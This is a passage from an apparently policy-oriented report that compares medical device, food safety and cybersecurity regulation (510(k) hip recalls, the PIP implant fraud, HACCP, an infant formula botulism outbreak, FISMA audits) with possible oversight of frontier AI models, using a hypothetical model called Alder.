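One metal-on-metal hip in use at the time, the Metasul, had good clinical evidence. But its cup had a layer of plastic between two layers of metal, and its head was no more than 32 mm across.

Even a correct finding that the new hip was equivalent to the three old ones could have been worthless as evidence of safety, because the old ones had failed so often. The new hip, the ASR XL, also failed often. In September 2008, two months after the clearance, Australia's joint replacement registry reported that patients with the device needed repeat surgery at a high rate. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the rate at about 13 percent within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide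 that year.

Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have caught the problem. Such a trial would have had to be large or slow. If 1 percent of ordinary hips and 2.6 percent of the new ones need repeat surgery within a year, a trial would need about 1,100 patients in each group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates after five years are 3 and 13 percent, about 115 patients in each group would be enough, but surgeons would have to wait five years for the result. The registries found the problem by counting operations that were happening anyway, but the patients who had those operations were exposed to the risk.

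Defenders of 510(k) can reply that this hip went through the wrong process. Metal-on-metal hips were Class III devices, which Congress had always intended to go through premarket approval. The law let some older types use 510(k) until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or wrote rules requiring approval. In December 2012, 19 types were still using 510(k). The FDA required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips in 2016.

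But surgical meshes, like hip implants, can have long chains with little evidence behind them. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 11 meshes that had each led to more than 100 later devices. None of the 11 had clinical data in a public FDA summary.

### Do problems pass from one device to the next?

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices on the 510(k) route that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Recall classes run in the opposite direction to device classes, so a Class I recall is the most serious kind and indicates a high probability of grave harm or death. The researchers identified predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those (44 percent) had at least one predicate that had also been subject to a Class I recall.

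That share means little without a comparison, so Kadakia and colleagues also built a matched control group. Devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely as the controls to have a Class I recall later, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.6 to 11.4. This is the best evidence that problems pass from predicates to later devices, but it is a correlation. The later device may inherit a design flaw, or both devices may come from a careless company or do a job in which any fault is dangerous. Matching cannot completely rule out these last two alternatives.

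A much larger study, *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023), found a weaker link. It used an algorithm to extract predicates from the documents of 35,176 devices, 11.4 percent of which had undergone a Class I or Class II recall by the end of 2020. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none. That is a large increase, but far less than sixfold, and it concerns fewer than 1 percent of the devices. The two results can both be right, since Everhart and colleagues also counted Class II recalls, which are more common and less serious. Devices that cited more predicates also had slightly more recalls. This fits the worry about split predicates, although complicated devices may simply need more comparisons.

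Recalls are a poor way to compare 510(k) clearance with premarket approval. Earlier researchers had reported that 71 percent of the most serious recalls involved 510(k) devices. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) pointed out that such figures ignore how many more of these devices there are. They followed 28,556 devices, 99 percent of them cleared through 510(k), and allowed for time on the market. Devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times the rate of Class I recalls, the most serious kind. Premarket approval handles higher-risk devices such as pacemakers, and the FDA watches them more closely after they go on sale, so these rates don't show that clinical trials make devices dangerous.

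Recall data may understate even a serious failure. Krumme, Gedik and Dubin (2024) explain in *Vigilance in Joint Implant Recalls and Reporting* that manufacturers issue nearly all recalls voluntarily. Reports of broken Profemur hip stems reached an FDA database 15 years before the recall. DePuy settled lawsuits over its ASR hips for more than $4 billion, yet the recall was only Class II. A study restricted to Class I recalls, like the one by Kadakia and colleagues, would therefore omit the ASR hip, the most notorious failure of the 510(k) route.

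### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

At the FDA's request, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then part of the US National Academies, reviewed the process. It concluded in 2011 that 510(k) is, with some exceptions, not intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and could not be made to do so as long as the test was equivalence to any previously cleared device. The test also screened out few devices with new technology. The Institute of Medicine reports that in a sample of decisions from 2005 to 2007, about 15 percent of submissions involved new technological characteristics, and the FDA found 99.5 percent of those equivalent. The committee recommended replacing the process with one that would assess devices before and after they go on sale.

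Supporters of 510(k) cited the low number of Class I recalls. The committee answered that the data on devices in use were too poor to show whether they were safe. But it saw no public health crisis, and it accepted that long clinical use justifies some confidence in the older devices.

The FDA and the industry both rejected the main recommendation, as FDAnews' *IOM* (2011) reported. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device center, wanted to keep the process but improve it. *Stifling Medical Device Innovation* (Pilot, 2011), a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argued that increasingly burdensome rules were already driving research abroad. The critics also had a good practical point, since the committee had not designed a replacement and admitted that the information needed to design one was missing.

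The defense is convincing for a wheelchair with a slightly different motor, because a clinical trial would be expensive and doctors would learn almost nothing from it. The defense is much less convincing when the differences are the reason for making the device, as with the large metal heads of the ASR XL.

### ISO 14971 and the PIP fraud

Device makers manage risk under ISO 14971, an international standard first published in 2000. Its steps resemble those described for Alder's developer. The manufacturer of a pump that delivers a drug into a vein, for example, has to state what the pump is for and look for hazards, such as a tired nurse typing 50 instead of 5, in both normal use and misuse that it can reasonably foresee.

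To reduce the risk, the manufacturer must prefer a safer design to an alarm, and an alarm to a warning in the manual. For example, it might design the pump to refuse any dose above a set limit. If the residual risk fails the manufacturer's own acceptance criteria and nothing more is practicable, it may go ahead only if the medical benefit outweighs that risk. It must also judge the residual risk of the whole device and revise its analysis when hospitals complain. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, the standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

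In Europe, private companies called notified bodies check most of this work, while in the United States the FDA sends its own investigators. An inspector can trace a hazard through the file to the safeguard and the test that showed it worked, or pick a recent complaint and ask whether the company revised its risk estimate. Inspectors have a much harder time noticing a hazard that nobody wrote down, or telling whether a probability of one in 100,000 should have been one in 1,000.

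All of this assumes that the files describe the real product. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified PIP's quality system, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, so PIP had time to hide the industrial silicone and the evidence of buying it. By the time French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

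TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too. But it had not tested implants from the production line or compared how much approved gel PIP bought with how many implants PIP sold. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make these checks or visit unannounced unless they had evidence that a device might not comply. The EU has since required surprise audits at least once every five years.

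The fraud shows that an auditor needs some evidence that the company doesn't control. For a model like Alder, the certifier could open an ordinary customer account and check that the version on sale behaves like the one in the laboratory. The case doesn't show that certifying quality systems is useless, since most manufacturers don't commit fraud.

### AI-enabled devices

Nearly all medical devices that contain AI have been cleared through 510(k). *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj et al., 2025) examined the public records of all 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. The records reported a study of clinical performance for 56 percent of the devices, stated that there had been no such study for 24 percent, and did not specify for the other 20 percent. The studies often reanalyzed old data, and only 12 devices had a randomized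 trial.

Evidence that these devices improve patients' health is rarer still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and three of those trials measured outcomes such as death or serious illness. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because the trials were found through links in FDA summaries. Software that sharpens a scan may also not need a trial that counts deaths. Still, a hospital deciding whether to buy one of these products usually has little evidence except a claim of accuracy.

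Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices have been uncommon, but many came soon after clearance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices, or 6.3 percent, had been recalled by November 2024, some more than once. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

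A newer analysis, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), makes that last finding look less secure. It used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. In the raw figures, 7.8 percent of devices with no clinical study were recalled, against 2.6 percent of those with one. But software built into a physical device was also recalled more often than standalone software, at 12.1 percent against 2.1 percent.

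After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9 percent chance of recall in its first year without a clinical study and 3.7 percent with one. The ranges around both estimates are wide and overlap almost entirely. They still conclude that missing evidence is associated with higher risk, which is plausible, but 43 recalls are too few to determine how much a clinical study helps.

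### Approving changes in advance

An AI developer may want to retrain its software every few months, whereas a hip implant stays the same after the FDA clears it. Under the older rules, each significant change needed a new submission. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get a set of future changes approved along with the original device. The manufacturer then doesn't need to file a new application for each change the plan covers, although some modifications still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA's current guidance on these plans for AI software is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

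A plan describes the changes, explains how the company will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Suppose a program flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might let the company retrain it on images from new brands of scanner, but release a new version only if it still finds at least 92 percent of the collapsed lungs in a locked set of 2,000 images. The company would need a new submission to have the program flag broken ribs as well, because that would change what the program is for.

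This combines the two approaches sensibly. The manufacturer works out in advance what could go wrong with its product, and the FDA then holds it to fixed tests. Such a plan could cover some changes to Alder, such as blocking a newly discovered phrasing or adding a language to the filter. The developer could specify the tests beforehand and run them on each update.

A change plan approved in advance could not cover a more capable successor. Such approval requires describing the change and the tests that would expose its dangers, which nobody can do for abilities that appear only after training. Approving a plan broad enough to permit "general improvements in reasoning" would mean approving abilities that nobody had assessed. Even in a small update, retraining may have side effects that the plan's fixed tests miss. That is a serious worry for a model with millions of uses, though only a modest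 one for a program with one job.

The FDA faces the same difficulty with medical products built on general-purpose models. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test, so the agency suggested borrowing from the way doctors qualify, with exams, supervision and public reporting. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, the FDA would expect more evidence for devices that act more independently or whose decisions matter more to the patient. Manufacturers might also have to monitor the underlying model, which another company usually owns and can change.

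These are only proposals. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the paper, which poses 26 questions, is not even draft guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports considering autonomy and consequences together, but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with competing advice. An exam for doctors works partly because anyone who passes it has also spent years in training and makes the kinds of mistakes people make. A model can pass the same exam and then fail in ways that no examiner thought to check.

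### What transfers to frontier AI

Device regulation depends heavily on intended use. The stated use determines which hazards the manufacturer must consider, what a trial should measure, which predicates are eligible and which updates a change plan can cover. If a company sold a version of Alder that only checked prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, regulators could apply these methods with few changes. Alder itself has no such limited use. Its developer could declare one in the terms of service, but people could still ask it about viruses. ISO 14971 does cover foreseeable misuse, but it is usually applied to mistakes, such as a nurse mistyping a dose, rather than to deliberate attacks, such as someone studying the pump to find a way to kill.

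Doctors can also observe the outcome they care about, such as whether a hip needs repeat surgery, and can use a registry to identify a bad design within months. Developers and hospitals could count some harms from AI models in the same way, such as injuries after wrong medical advice, if they pooled their records. The Australian registry is probably the best model to copy, because it recorded the number of operations as well as the failures. But researchers can't run a trial in which the outcome is a pandemic, so they have to use a milder substitute, as Hong and colleagues did with their laboratory tasks for novices.

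The people at risk also differ. Patients who get a new hip are identifiable, have consented, and stand to benefit from the operation that might hurt them. When a device maker weighs residual risk against benefit, both fall mostly on the same people. If Alder helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would never have used it, so its developer can't justify that risk just by citing the benefits to users, as a pump manufacturer can cite the benefits to patients who needed the drug.

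AI developers have one advantage over DePuy, which could not recall an implanted hip without sending the patient back to surgery. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from all users within minutes, as long as nobody else has a copy of the weights.

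## What does food safety regulation show?

A food company can recall a bad batch, but usually only after people have eaten some of it. It can't test everything first, because laboratory testing uses up the food. NASA faced this problem in the 1960s, when it asked the food company Pillsbury to make safe meals for astronauts. *One HACCP, Two Approaches* (Hyde, Hoflund and Pautz) traces today's main food safety system, hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), to that request. A company using HACCP looks for the steps at which its food could become dangerous and controls them, so it relies less on inspecting the finished product.

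The EU requires nearly all food businesses except farms to use HACCP. The United States requires it for meat, seafood and juice, and a 2011 law gave most other food manufacturers similar duties.

### A plan for cooked chicken

Suppose a factory cooks chicken strips that customers will eat cold. This table applies the seven principles of HACCP to it, with invented figures.

| Principle | What the factory does |
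|---|---|
| 1. Analyze the hazards | Staff follow the chicken from delivery to packing and list what could go wrong. Raw chicken often carries *Salmonella*, and customers won't cook the strips again. |
| 2. Identify critical control points | The oven is the only step that kills *Salmonella*, so it is a critical control point. |
| 3. Set a critical limit for each | The center of the thickest strip must stay at 70°C or above for at least 28 seconds. |
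| 4. Monitor | A probe records the temperature of every batch. |
| 5. Plan corrective actions | If a batch falls short, staff cook it again or throw it away, then find and fix the cause. |
| 6. Verify | A supervisor checks the probe against a second thermometer, and a laboratory tests some finished strips. |
| 7. Keep records | The factory keeps the temperature logs, repairs and test results for inspectors. |

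The limit comes from measurements of how fast the bacteria die. Suppose holding the chicken at 70°C kills 90 percent of the remaining *Salmonella* every 4 seconds. After seven of these reductions, or 28 seconds, one bacterium in 10 million survives. If each reduction takes 40 seconds at 64°C, about 20 percent survive after 28 seconds. A thermometer can detect this six-degree drop, which makes the chicken dangerous.

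HACCP combines the two approaches to assurance. The factory manages risk by identifying its own hazards and deciding where to control them. An inspector can then check compliance by comparing the temperature log with the limit. But this check covers only the hazards the factory identified. Some bacteria form spores that survive cooking and can multiply if the chicken cools slowly. If the factory overlooks them, its plan will have no limit for cooling, and it can follow the plan perfectly and still sell dangerous chicken.

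### The 1996 rule and Supreme Beef

For most of the twentieth century, US meat inspectors looked for bad meat by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that can't detect bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) required meat and poultry plants to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) plans. Plants didn't need advance approval for their plans, but USDA could review them later. It also set performance standards for *Salmonella*, so it could check results as well as plans.

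For ground beef, the standard allowed *Salmonella* in no more than 7.5 percent of samples. USDA took 53 samples and allowed five positives. A plant at the limit would fail this test about one time in five, while a plant with twice the permitted contamination would pass about one time in six.

Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground meat it bought from slaughterhouses, repeatedly failed USDA's *Salmonella* standard. USDA moved to withdraw its inspectors, which would have shut the plant. The company sued, arguing that the meat already carried *Salmonella* when it arrived. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled for the company. As Coglianese and Lazer summarize the decision, the standard exceeded USDA's legal authority because it partly measured contamination that was there before the meat reached the plant.

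A grinder that bought beef with a 10 percent contamination rate and handled it perfectly would fail the test, while one that bought beef at 2 percent and added 3 percentage points with dirty equipment would pass. The results would correctly show which beef was safer, but would be wrong about which plant was cleaner.

The court was interpreting a statute about insanitary plants, so its ruling doesn't mean the test was useless. Customers don't care where the *Salmonella* came from, and a grinder can choose better suppliers. USDA could also have tested meat both entering and leaving the plant, which would have shown how much contamination the plant itself added, at roughly twice the cost. Another option is to publish the results. *Food safety, reputation, and regulation* (Bovay, 2022) cites research finding that chicken plants' *Salmonella* results improved when the government disclosed them.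 Disclosure puts pressure on a company without requiring proof of who caused the contamination.

### Did HACCP make food safer?

The early figures were encouraging. Coglianese and Lazer report that the share of USDA samples containing *Salmonella* fell by about 10 to 60 percent after HACCP began, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven bacteria that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. But these are before-and-after comparisons, so changes in farming, refrigeration and cooking habits may explain some of the declines. The meat rule also introduced HACCP plans and *Salmonella* standards together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

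When USDA reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44 and incomplete hazard analyses at 42, which is another reason for doubt. The 47 were less than 1 percent of all plants and may not have been typical. If they were typical, either flawed plans still do a lot of good or something else caused much of the improvement.

The best evidence concerns juice. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) estimates that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favorably with its costs. The paper applies difference-in-differences to CDC data from 1998 to 2008, comparing the change in a group the rule affected with the change in one it did not, which removes trends common to both.

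This is a better design than a before-and-after comparison, but it can't remove influences that are specific to juice. FDA proposed the rule because of recent outbreaks, and an unusually bad period is often followed by a better one anyway. Buzby and Crutchfield note that FDA also required warning labels on untreated juice from 1998, which may have changed what people bought. Outbreaks are also irregular, so one large outbreak before the rule could account for much of a difference of about 500 cases a year. Even if the rule prevented all those illnesses, it also required processors to cut the most important germ 100,000-fold, and that fixed standard may have contributed more than the hazard analysis.

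The effect of a food safety rule is hard to detect in national figures. According to Bovay, the standard estimate of foodborne illnesses contracted in the United States each year is 48 million, with a 90 percent credible interval from 26 to 74 million. With that much uncertainty, a rule could prevent a million illnesses a year without visibly changing the estimate. Bovay's own analysis found no improvement in the safety of fresh produce after a newer federal rule for farms took effect.

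### The case against mandatory HACCP

Some critics think that the government spoiled a useful tool for companies by making it compulsory. *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, Senate testimony from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, says that the tool became a source of paperwork for regulators and describes the mandates for seafood, juice and meat as three failures.

The seafood example is the most convincing. The main danger was raw oysters, which have no cooking step for HACCP to control. Oyster illnesses roughly doubled by 2011, according to the testimony, though warmer water or better reporting might explain some of the increase. Meanwhile, every other seafood company had to write a plan too.

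The testimony also says that juice needed pasteurization, not HACCP. This is less persuasive, because pasteurizing was the obvious way to achieve the 100,000-fold reduction that the rule required. The complaint about cost is fairer. FDA expected the juice rule to cost $23 million a year once it was running, which, given Minor and Parrett's estimate, comes to roughly $45,000 to $50,000 per illness prevented. That is a lot to spend to prevent a few days of stomach trouble, but not to prevent a death or a child's kidney failure, so whether the rule was worth its cost depends on how severe the illnesses were and how many went unreported.

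USDA estimated that the meat rule would cost $2.2 billion over 20 years and would pay for itself if it cut foodborne illness by 14 to 17 percent. The department admitted that it couldn't predict whether the rule would do so. The 23 percent fall in illnesses doesn't show whether it did, because that figure covered all foods and the fall had many possible causes.

### When to require a plan

Coglianese and Lazer defend management-based regulation mainly for industries where companies differ and outcomes are hard to measure. Elsewhere, a regulator can set a performance standard or order every company to use the same equipment. The food industry often meets both conditions, because factories differ greatly and fresh meat may have to leave the plant before the laboratory results come back.

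The regulator must then be able to judge the plans, which is difficult for the same reasons. USDA had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could check only whether staff followed the plant's plan, not whether the plan was good. Officials in USDA's two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review all their plants' plans. FDA visited fish processors once a year, and about half the time the production line it had chosen to inspect wasn't running.

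Companies may also hide what they know. A company is best placed to find an obscure hazard in its own factory, so it can also leave that hazard out of its plan with little risk that an inspector will notice. Coglianese and Lazer think a planning requirement may be enough where safety also saves the company money, but that otherwise regulators have to make companies carry out their plans and check that they do.

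### High scores before deadly outbreaks

Besides relying on government inspectors, many large retailers require suppliers to hold a private food safety certificate. Suppliers usually have to pay an outside auditor to visit for this certification.

In 2008 an auditor rated the Georgia plant of Peanut Corporation of America "superior". By early 2009, *Salmonella* in the company's products had made more than 700 people ill and may have contributed to nine deaths. Investigators found that the company had shipped peanut products after tests detected *Salmonella* in them. An auditor who trusted the company's records had little chance of discovering these shipments. A court later sentenced the company's chief executive to 28 years in prison.

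Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, hid much less. In July 2011 an auditor gave its packing house 96 percent, again a "superior" rating. The auditor noted that the farm washed its melons without disinfectant in the water, but the scoring system gave this important hazard too little weight to affect the result. Within weeks of the audit, people began falling ill from *Listeria* on the melons, and 33 died.

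*Essays on Food Safety Economics* (Wang, 2023) provides better evidence of how well certification usually works than two scandals can. It matches certification results for US meat and poultry plants with federal inspection records. Plants with higher ratings complied with more of the government's sanitation rules, but their ratings did not predict whether they passed the government's tests for pathogens, which matter more to people eating the meat.

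Wang also found that sanitation gradually improved after the first audit at plants that joined the Safe Quality Food program, but not at those that joined the British Retail Consortium's. Many retailers accept either certificate, so a buyer could easily treat them as equivalent. The difference in sanitation may come from the standards, the auditors or the kind of plant that chooses each program. Later audits to renew a certificate had no significant effect under either program.

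Ratings may fail to predict contamination partly because pathogen tests are infrequent and their results depend heavily on chance. The audits are also limited, because auditors usually come for a few days, on a date or in a period known in advance, and review documents and watch the work without testing the food. Wang gives the example of Central Valley Meat in California, which had held ratings of A or AA since 2013. In 2019 investigators traced some of the ground beef in a *Salmonella* outbreak to the company. The outbreak made 13 people ill, one of whom died.

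### Botulism in infant formula

In November 2025, health officials noticed that many babies with botulism had drunk the same powdered formula. Botulism is poisoning by a nerve toxin that the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum* produces. The bacterium's spores rarely harm adults but can grow inside an infant and produce the toxin.

FDA's *Executive Incident Summary* (2026) reports that 84 infants nationwide had received treatment for botulism since August, and 36 of them had consumed powdered formula. Fifteen of those 36 had consumed ByHeart, a brand with about 1 percent of the market. The pattern stood out because fewer than one would have been expected if the brand had made no difference. Investigators eventually counted 48 cases in 17 states. All the babies went to the hospital, and all survived.

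ByHeart should have considered *C. botulinum*, which FDA named in a March 2023 letter telling formula manufacturers to consider every known or reasonably foreseeable biological hazard. It is unclear whether ByHeart's hazard analysis listed it. FDA's *Establishment Inspection Report* describes a visit to the company's Iowa plant in February 2025, nine months before the recall. Inspectors reviewed the hazard analysis and gave the company a copy of the 2023 letter, but they tested their swabs from the plant only for *Salmonella* and *Cronobacter*, the bacteria that formula makers usually worry about.

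The inspectors found problems, including rodents and poor monitoring of a floor where *Cronobacter* had been detected, but none of these seems to have caused the outbreak. *After Infant Botulism Outbreak, FDA Shares Root Cause Analysis Findings* (Henderson, 2026) reports that FDA did not find that hygiene failures had contributed. A later inspection report, quoted by the food safety lawyer Marler (2026) in *FDA's ByHeart inspection report is finally public*, concluded that raw materials were a more likely source than the plant's equipment or storage. Genetic sequencing matched bacteria from organic milk powder with bacteria from the formula and from a sick baby. But FDA's inspection of the milk powder plant found nothing objectionable, and nobody has established how the spores got into the powder.

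ByHeart's own checks had the same gap. In May 2025, FDA sent the company a complaint about an illness. FDA's *Establishment Inspection Report Amendment 1* records that ByHeart reviewed its production records and test results, found no evidence of contamination and concluded that all its controls were effective. The illness may have been unrelated to botulism, but negative results for other bacteria were no reason to rule botulism out.

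Even with *C. botulinum* in its plan, the company would have needed a way to control it. The spores survive ordinary pasteurization, and a laboratory can take two weeks or more to confirm a result. Testing can also miss them. Of 26 samples that FDA collected during the investigation, only two were positive. At that rate, a manufacturer that tested five samples would get five negative results about two-thirds of the time. The rate could be even lower in routine testing, because FDA was sampling material it already suspected.

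### What regulators changed

FDA has so far urged manufacturers to take more care but has not required a new test. In June 2026, it announced a second outbreak, involving formula from Nara Organics, which had bought milk from the same supplier as ByHeart. In a letter to the industry that July, FDA (2026) reminded manufacturers of their duty to analyze hazards and verify suppliers. It also said it had sought an international risk assessment and asked an expert body to reconsider its advice on testing. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) describes the letter as advisory because it leaves the choice of checks to each manufacturer.

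In October the government announced its largest update to infant formula standards in nearly 30 years. Gounder (2026), in *The FDA answered a botulism outbreak with a vitamin rule*, points out that the update still does not require testing for *C. botulinum*. A petition now asks the FDA to add botulism to the list of required tests for formula. Marler (2026), in *Comments sought on FDA petition to add botulism to the infant formula testing list*, argues that the FDA can do this without a new law.

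FDA has some reason to hesitate. Spores are common in the environment and do not always make a food dangerous, so it is hard to set a pass mark. But the delay in getting results is a much weaker objection for formula than for fresh meat. Two of the recalled ByHeart lots had a shelf life of about 19 months, so the company could have waited two weeks for a result. ByHeart said in June that it would test every dairy ingredient and finished batch before release. Such testing would miss some contamination, but requiring it would give manufacturers a reason to look for the organism before babies became ill.

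### What food has that frontier AI lacks

Food regulators know most of the organisms they need to control and have laboratory tests for them. The formula outbreak shows that even this knowledge and these tests are not always enough. Developers of frontier AI have a much less complete list of hazards, and experts still disagree about what many of the developers' tests measure.

A critical limit also works better for an oven than for a filter on a model's answers, because attackers adapt to the filter. Fixed limits are more promising for the systems around the model. Alder's developer could require its filter to check every answer and shut the service down automatically if the filter stopped working. The developer could also cap the amount of data that may leave the servers holding the weights. HACCP would require the developer to decide on the corrective action beforehand, while most safety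 frameworks leave that choice until something has gone wrong.

Supreme Beef's problem is likely to recur in AI because many companies build products on models they buy from others. If a medical chatbot built on Alder gives dangerous advice, a test of the chatbot won't show whether the fault came from Alder or from the company's own changes. An assessor could run the same test on Alder and the chatbot if the chatbot company has access to the underlying model. In FDA's view, a formula manufacturer with no later step that kills germs must treat its ingredient supplier as part of its own production process. That rule is sensible, and AI should have a similar one: a company that cannot correct a model's dangerous behavior should have to find out how its supplier controls that behavior.

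The surveillance that caught the formula outbreak may be the hardest part of food safety to copy for AI. A single California program supplies the treatment for infant botulism nationwide, so its staff could see a pattern that no hospital would have noticed alone. Sequencing then connected a baby's illness to one production lot of milk powder. Even so, investigators later identified a case from December 2023, almost two years before the recall. No comparable body collects reports of serious harm from AI. If regulators created one, developers' logs could help trace common harms, such as fraud, to a particular model. But the first report would come too late to prevent a harm that might happen only once and kill thousands of people.

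## What does cybersecurity regulation show?

People who attack computer networks study their targets' defenses, which the bacteria in a food factory cannot do. Attackers can read the published standard that a company meets and look for what it leaves out. Software also keeps changing, because its makers issue frequent updates and customers connect it to new systems. Developers of frontier AI face both problems, so cybersecurity is a closer analogue than the safety of hip implants or cooked chicken.

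The analogy with cybersecurity is limited because AI models can be harder to fix than ordinary software. A software company can usually patch a specific flaw, but Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that an AI developer can't simply patch a dangerous ability that a model acquired during training, and may have to retrain the whole model.

### From certification to accepted risk

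The Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA) of 2002 required agencies to list their computer systems, assess the risks, install security controls such as passwords and backups, and have each system certified and accredited. According to Route Fifty's *Senate revisits FISMA* (2008), agencies and security experts complained from the start that the law would become a "paperwork drill".

Route Fifty's *Compliance reporting bogs down cybersecurity, officials say* (2009) reports that Senator Tom Carper told a hearing that agencies spent about $7 billion a year protecting their networks, including $1.3 billion on required paperwork. Nextgov's *Compliance focus is hampering cybersecurity, critics say* (2009) reports that Carper also criticized reliance on a "snapshot" of each agency's preparedness every three years. Vivek Kundra, the federal chief information officer, agreed, saying in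 Washington Technology's *Consensus is growing for the reform of flawed FISMA* (2010) that "we will never get to security through compliance alone".

Some officials blamed the way agencies had implemented the law, not the law itself. David Stender, who ran information security at the tax service, said in GCN's *Contrary to popular opinion, FISMA can improve security, agency officials say* (2011) that agencies had worked through even non-mandatory requirements because complying was easier than improving security. That is a fair defense of the statute, which did call for risk assessment. But according to testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2012), the law's wording kept officials from making bigger changes to wasteful audits and reports.

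NIST had meanwhile replaced certification and accreditation with its Risk Management Framework, now set out in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). Under the framework, an agency first decides how much harm a breach of the system would do. It then selects controls from a catalogue, installs them and has an assessor check them. A senior official reads the results and decides whether the system may operate.

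In this last step, the authorization to operate, an official formally accepts the residual risk. If the assessor of a benefits website finds two controls missing, the official can refuse authorization or grant it with a schedule for adding them. Either way, one identifiable person takes responsibility for the decision. Most AI safety frameworks are less clear about who takes that responsibility. The cybersecurity framework still starts from a fixed catalogue of controls, though, so an agency can follow it by filling in the catalogue and asking the official to sign.

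An authorization can go out of date within weeks, so the White House budget office told agencies to move to continuous monitoring. Under NIST's *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization*, the official reviews new evidence at set intervals instead of signing for a fixed term, and decides each time whether the risk "remains acceptable" (NIST's wording, quoted in Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization*).

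Even so, in September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a replacement for its version of the framework, which it called "overly reliant on static checklists". A department promoting a new system has reason to disparage the old one, but critics made almost the same complaint about FISMA, and this time it was about a risk management process.

### What the audits found

When Congress updated FISMA in 2014, it required each agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to judge whether security was effective as well as whether the agency complied. *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024), from the inspectors' council, CIGIE, explains that inspectors general had previously answered mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agency had given its staff security training. They now use a five-level scale. Level 4, at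 which an agency measures how well its controls work, normally counts as effective.

*OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that inspectors rated no more than eight of 23 large civilian agencies effective at information security in any year from 2017 to 2022. CIGIE gives a higher figure of about 60 percent for 2020 to 2023 because it includes some 60 smaller agencies, which tend to score better.

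The ratings are also hard to compare, since inspectors may depart from level 4 as the threshold for an effective program if they think an agency's circumstances justify it. In 2022 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scored level 3 in all five areas, and its inspector called the program effective. The Department of Energy matched those scores in four areas and reached level 4 in the fifth, but its inspector called the program ineffective.

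GAO's figures for 2022 also show how little officials may know about the risks they accept:

| Step | Share of 6,218 federal systems |
|---|---|
| An official had authorized the system | 95% |
| The agency had tested its controls by automated means | 20% |
| A red team had attacked it, as a real adversary might | 5% |

Not every system needs a red team. But an official who signs without any such test relies mainly on documents describing the controls.

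Counting the controls can mislead as well. One agency gave GAO the example of an organization with ten systems. Nine are single servers that encrypt their stored data. The tenth has 100,000 devices holding sensitive data and encrypts none of it. The organization scores 90 percent on the official encryption metric, although fewer than one in 10,000 of its devices is encrypted. GAO found that technology offices at 15 of 24 agencies wanted the metrics to focus more on risk and less on compliance.

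None of this shows whether the law has prevented attacks. Civilian agencies reported 35,277 incidents in 2017 and 30,659 in 2022, but the drop could mean that fewer attacks succeeded or that agencies detected fewer of them. Detection was the large agencies' lowest-scoring area in 2022.

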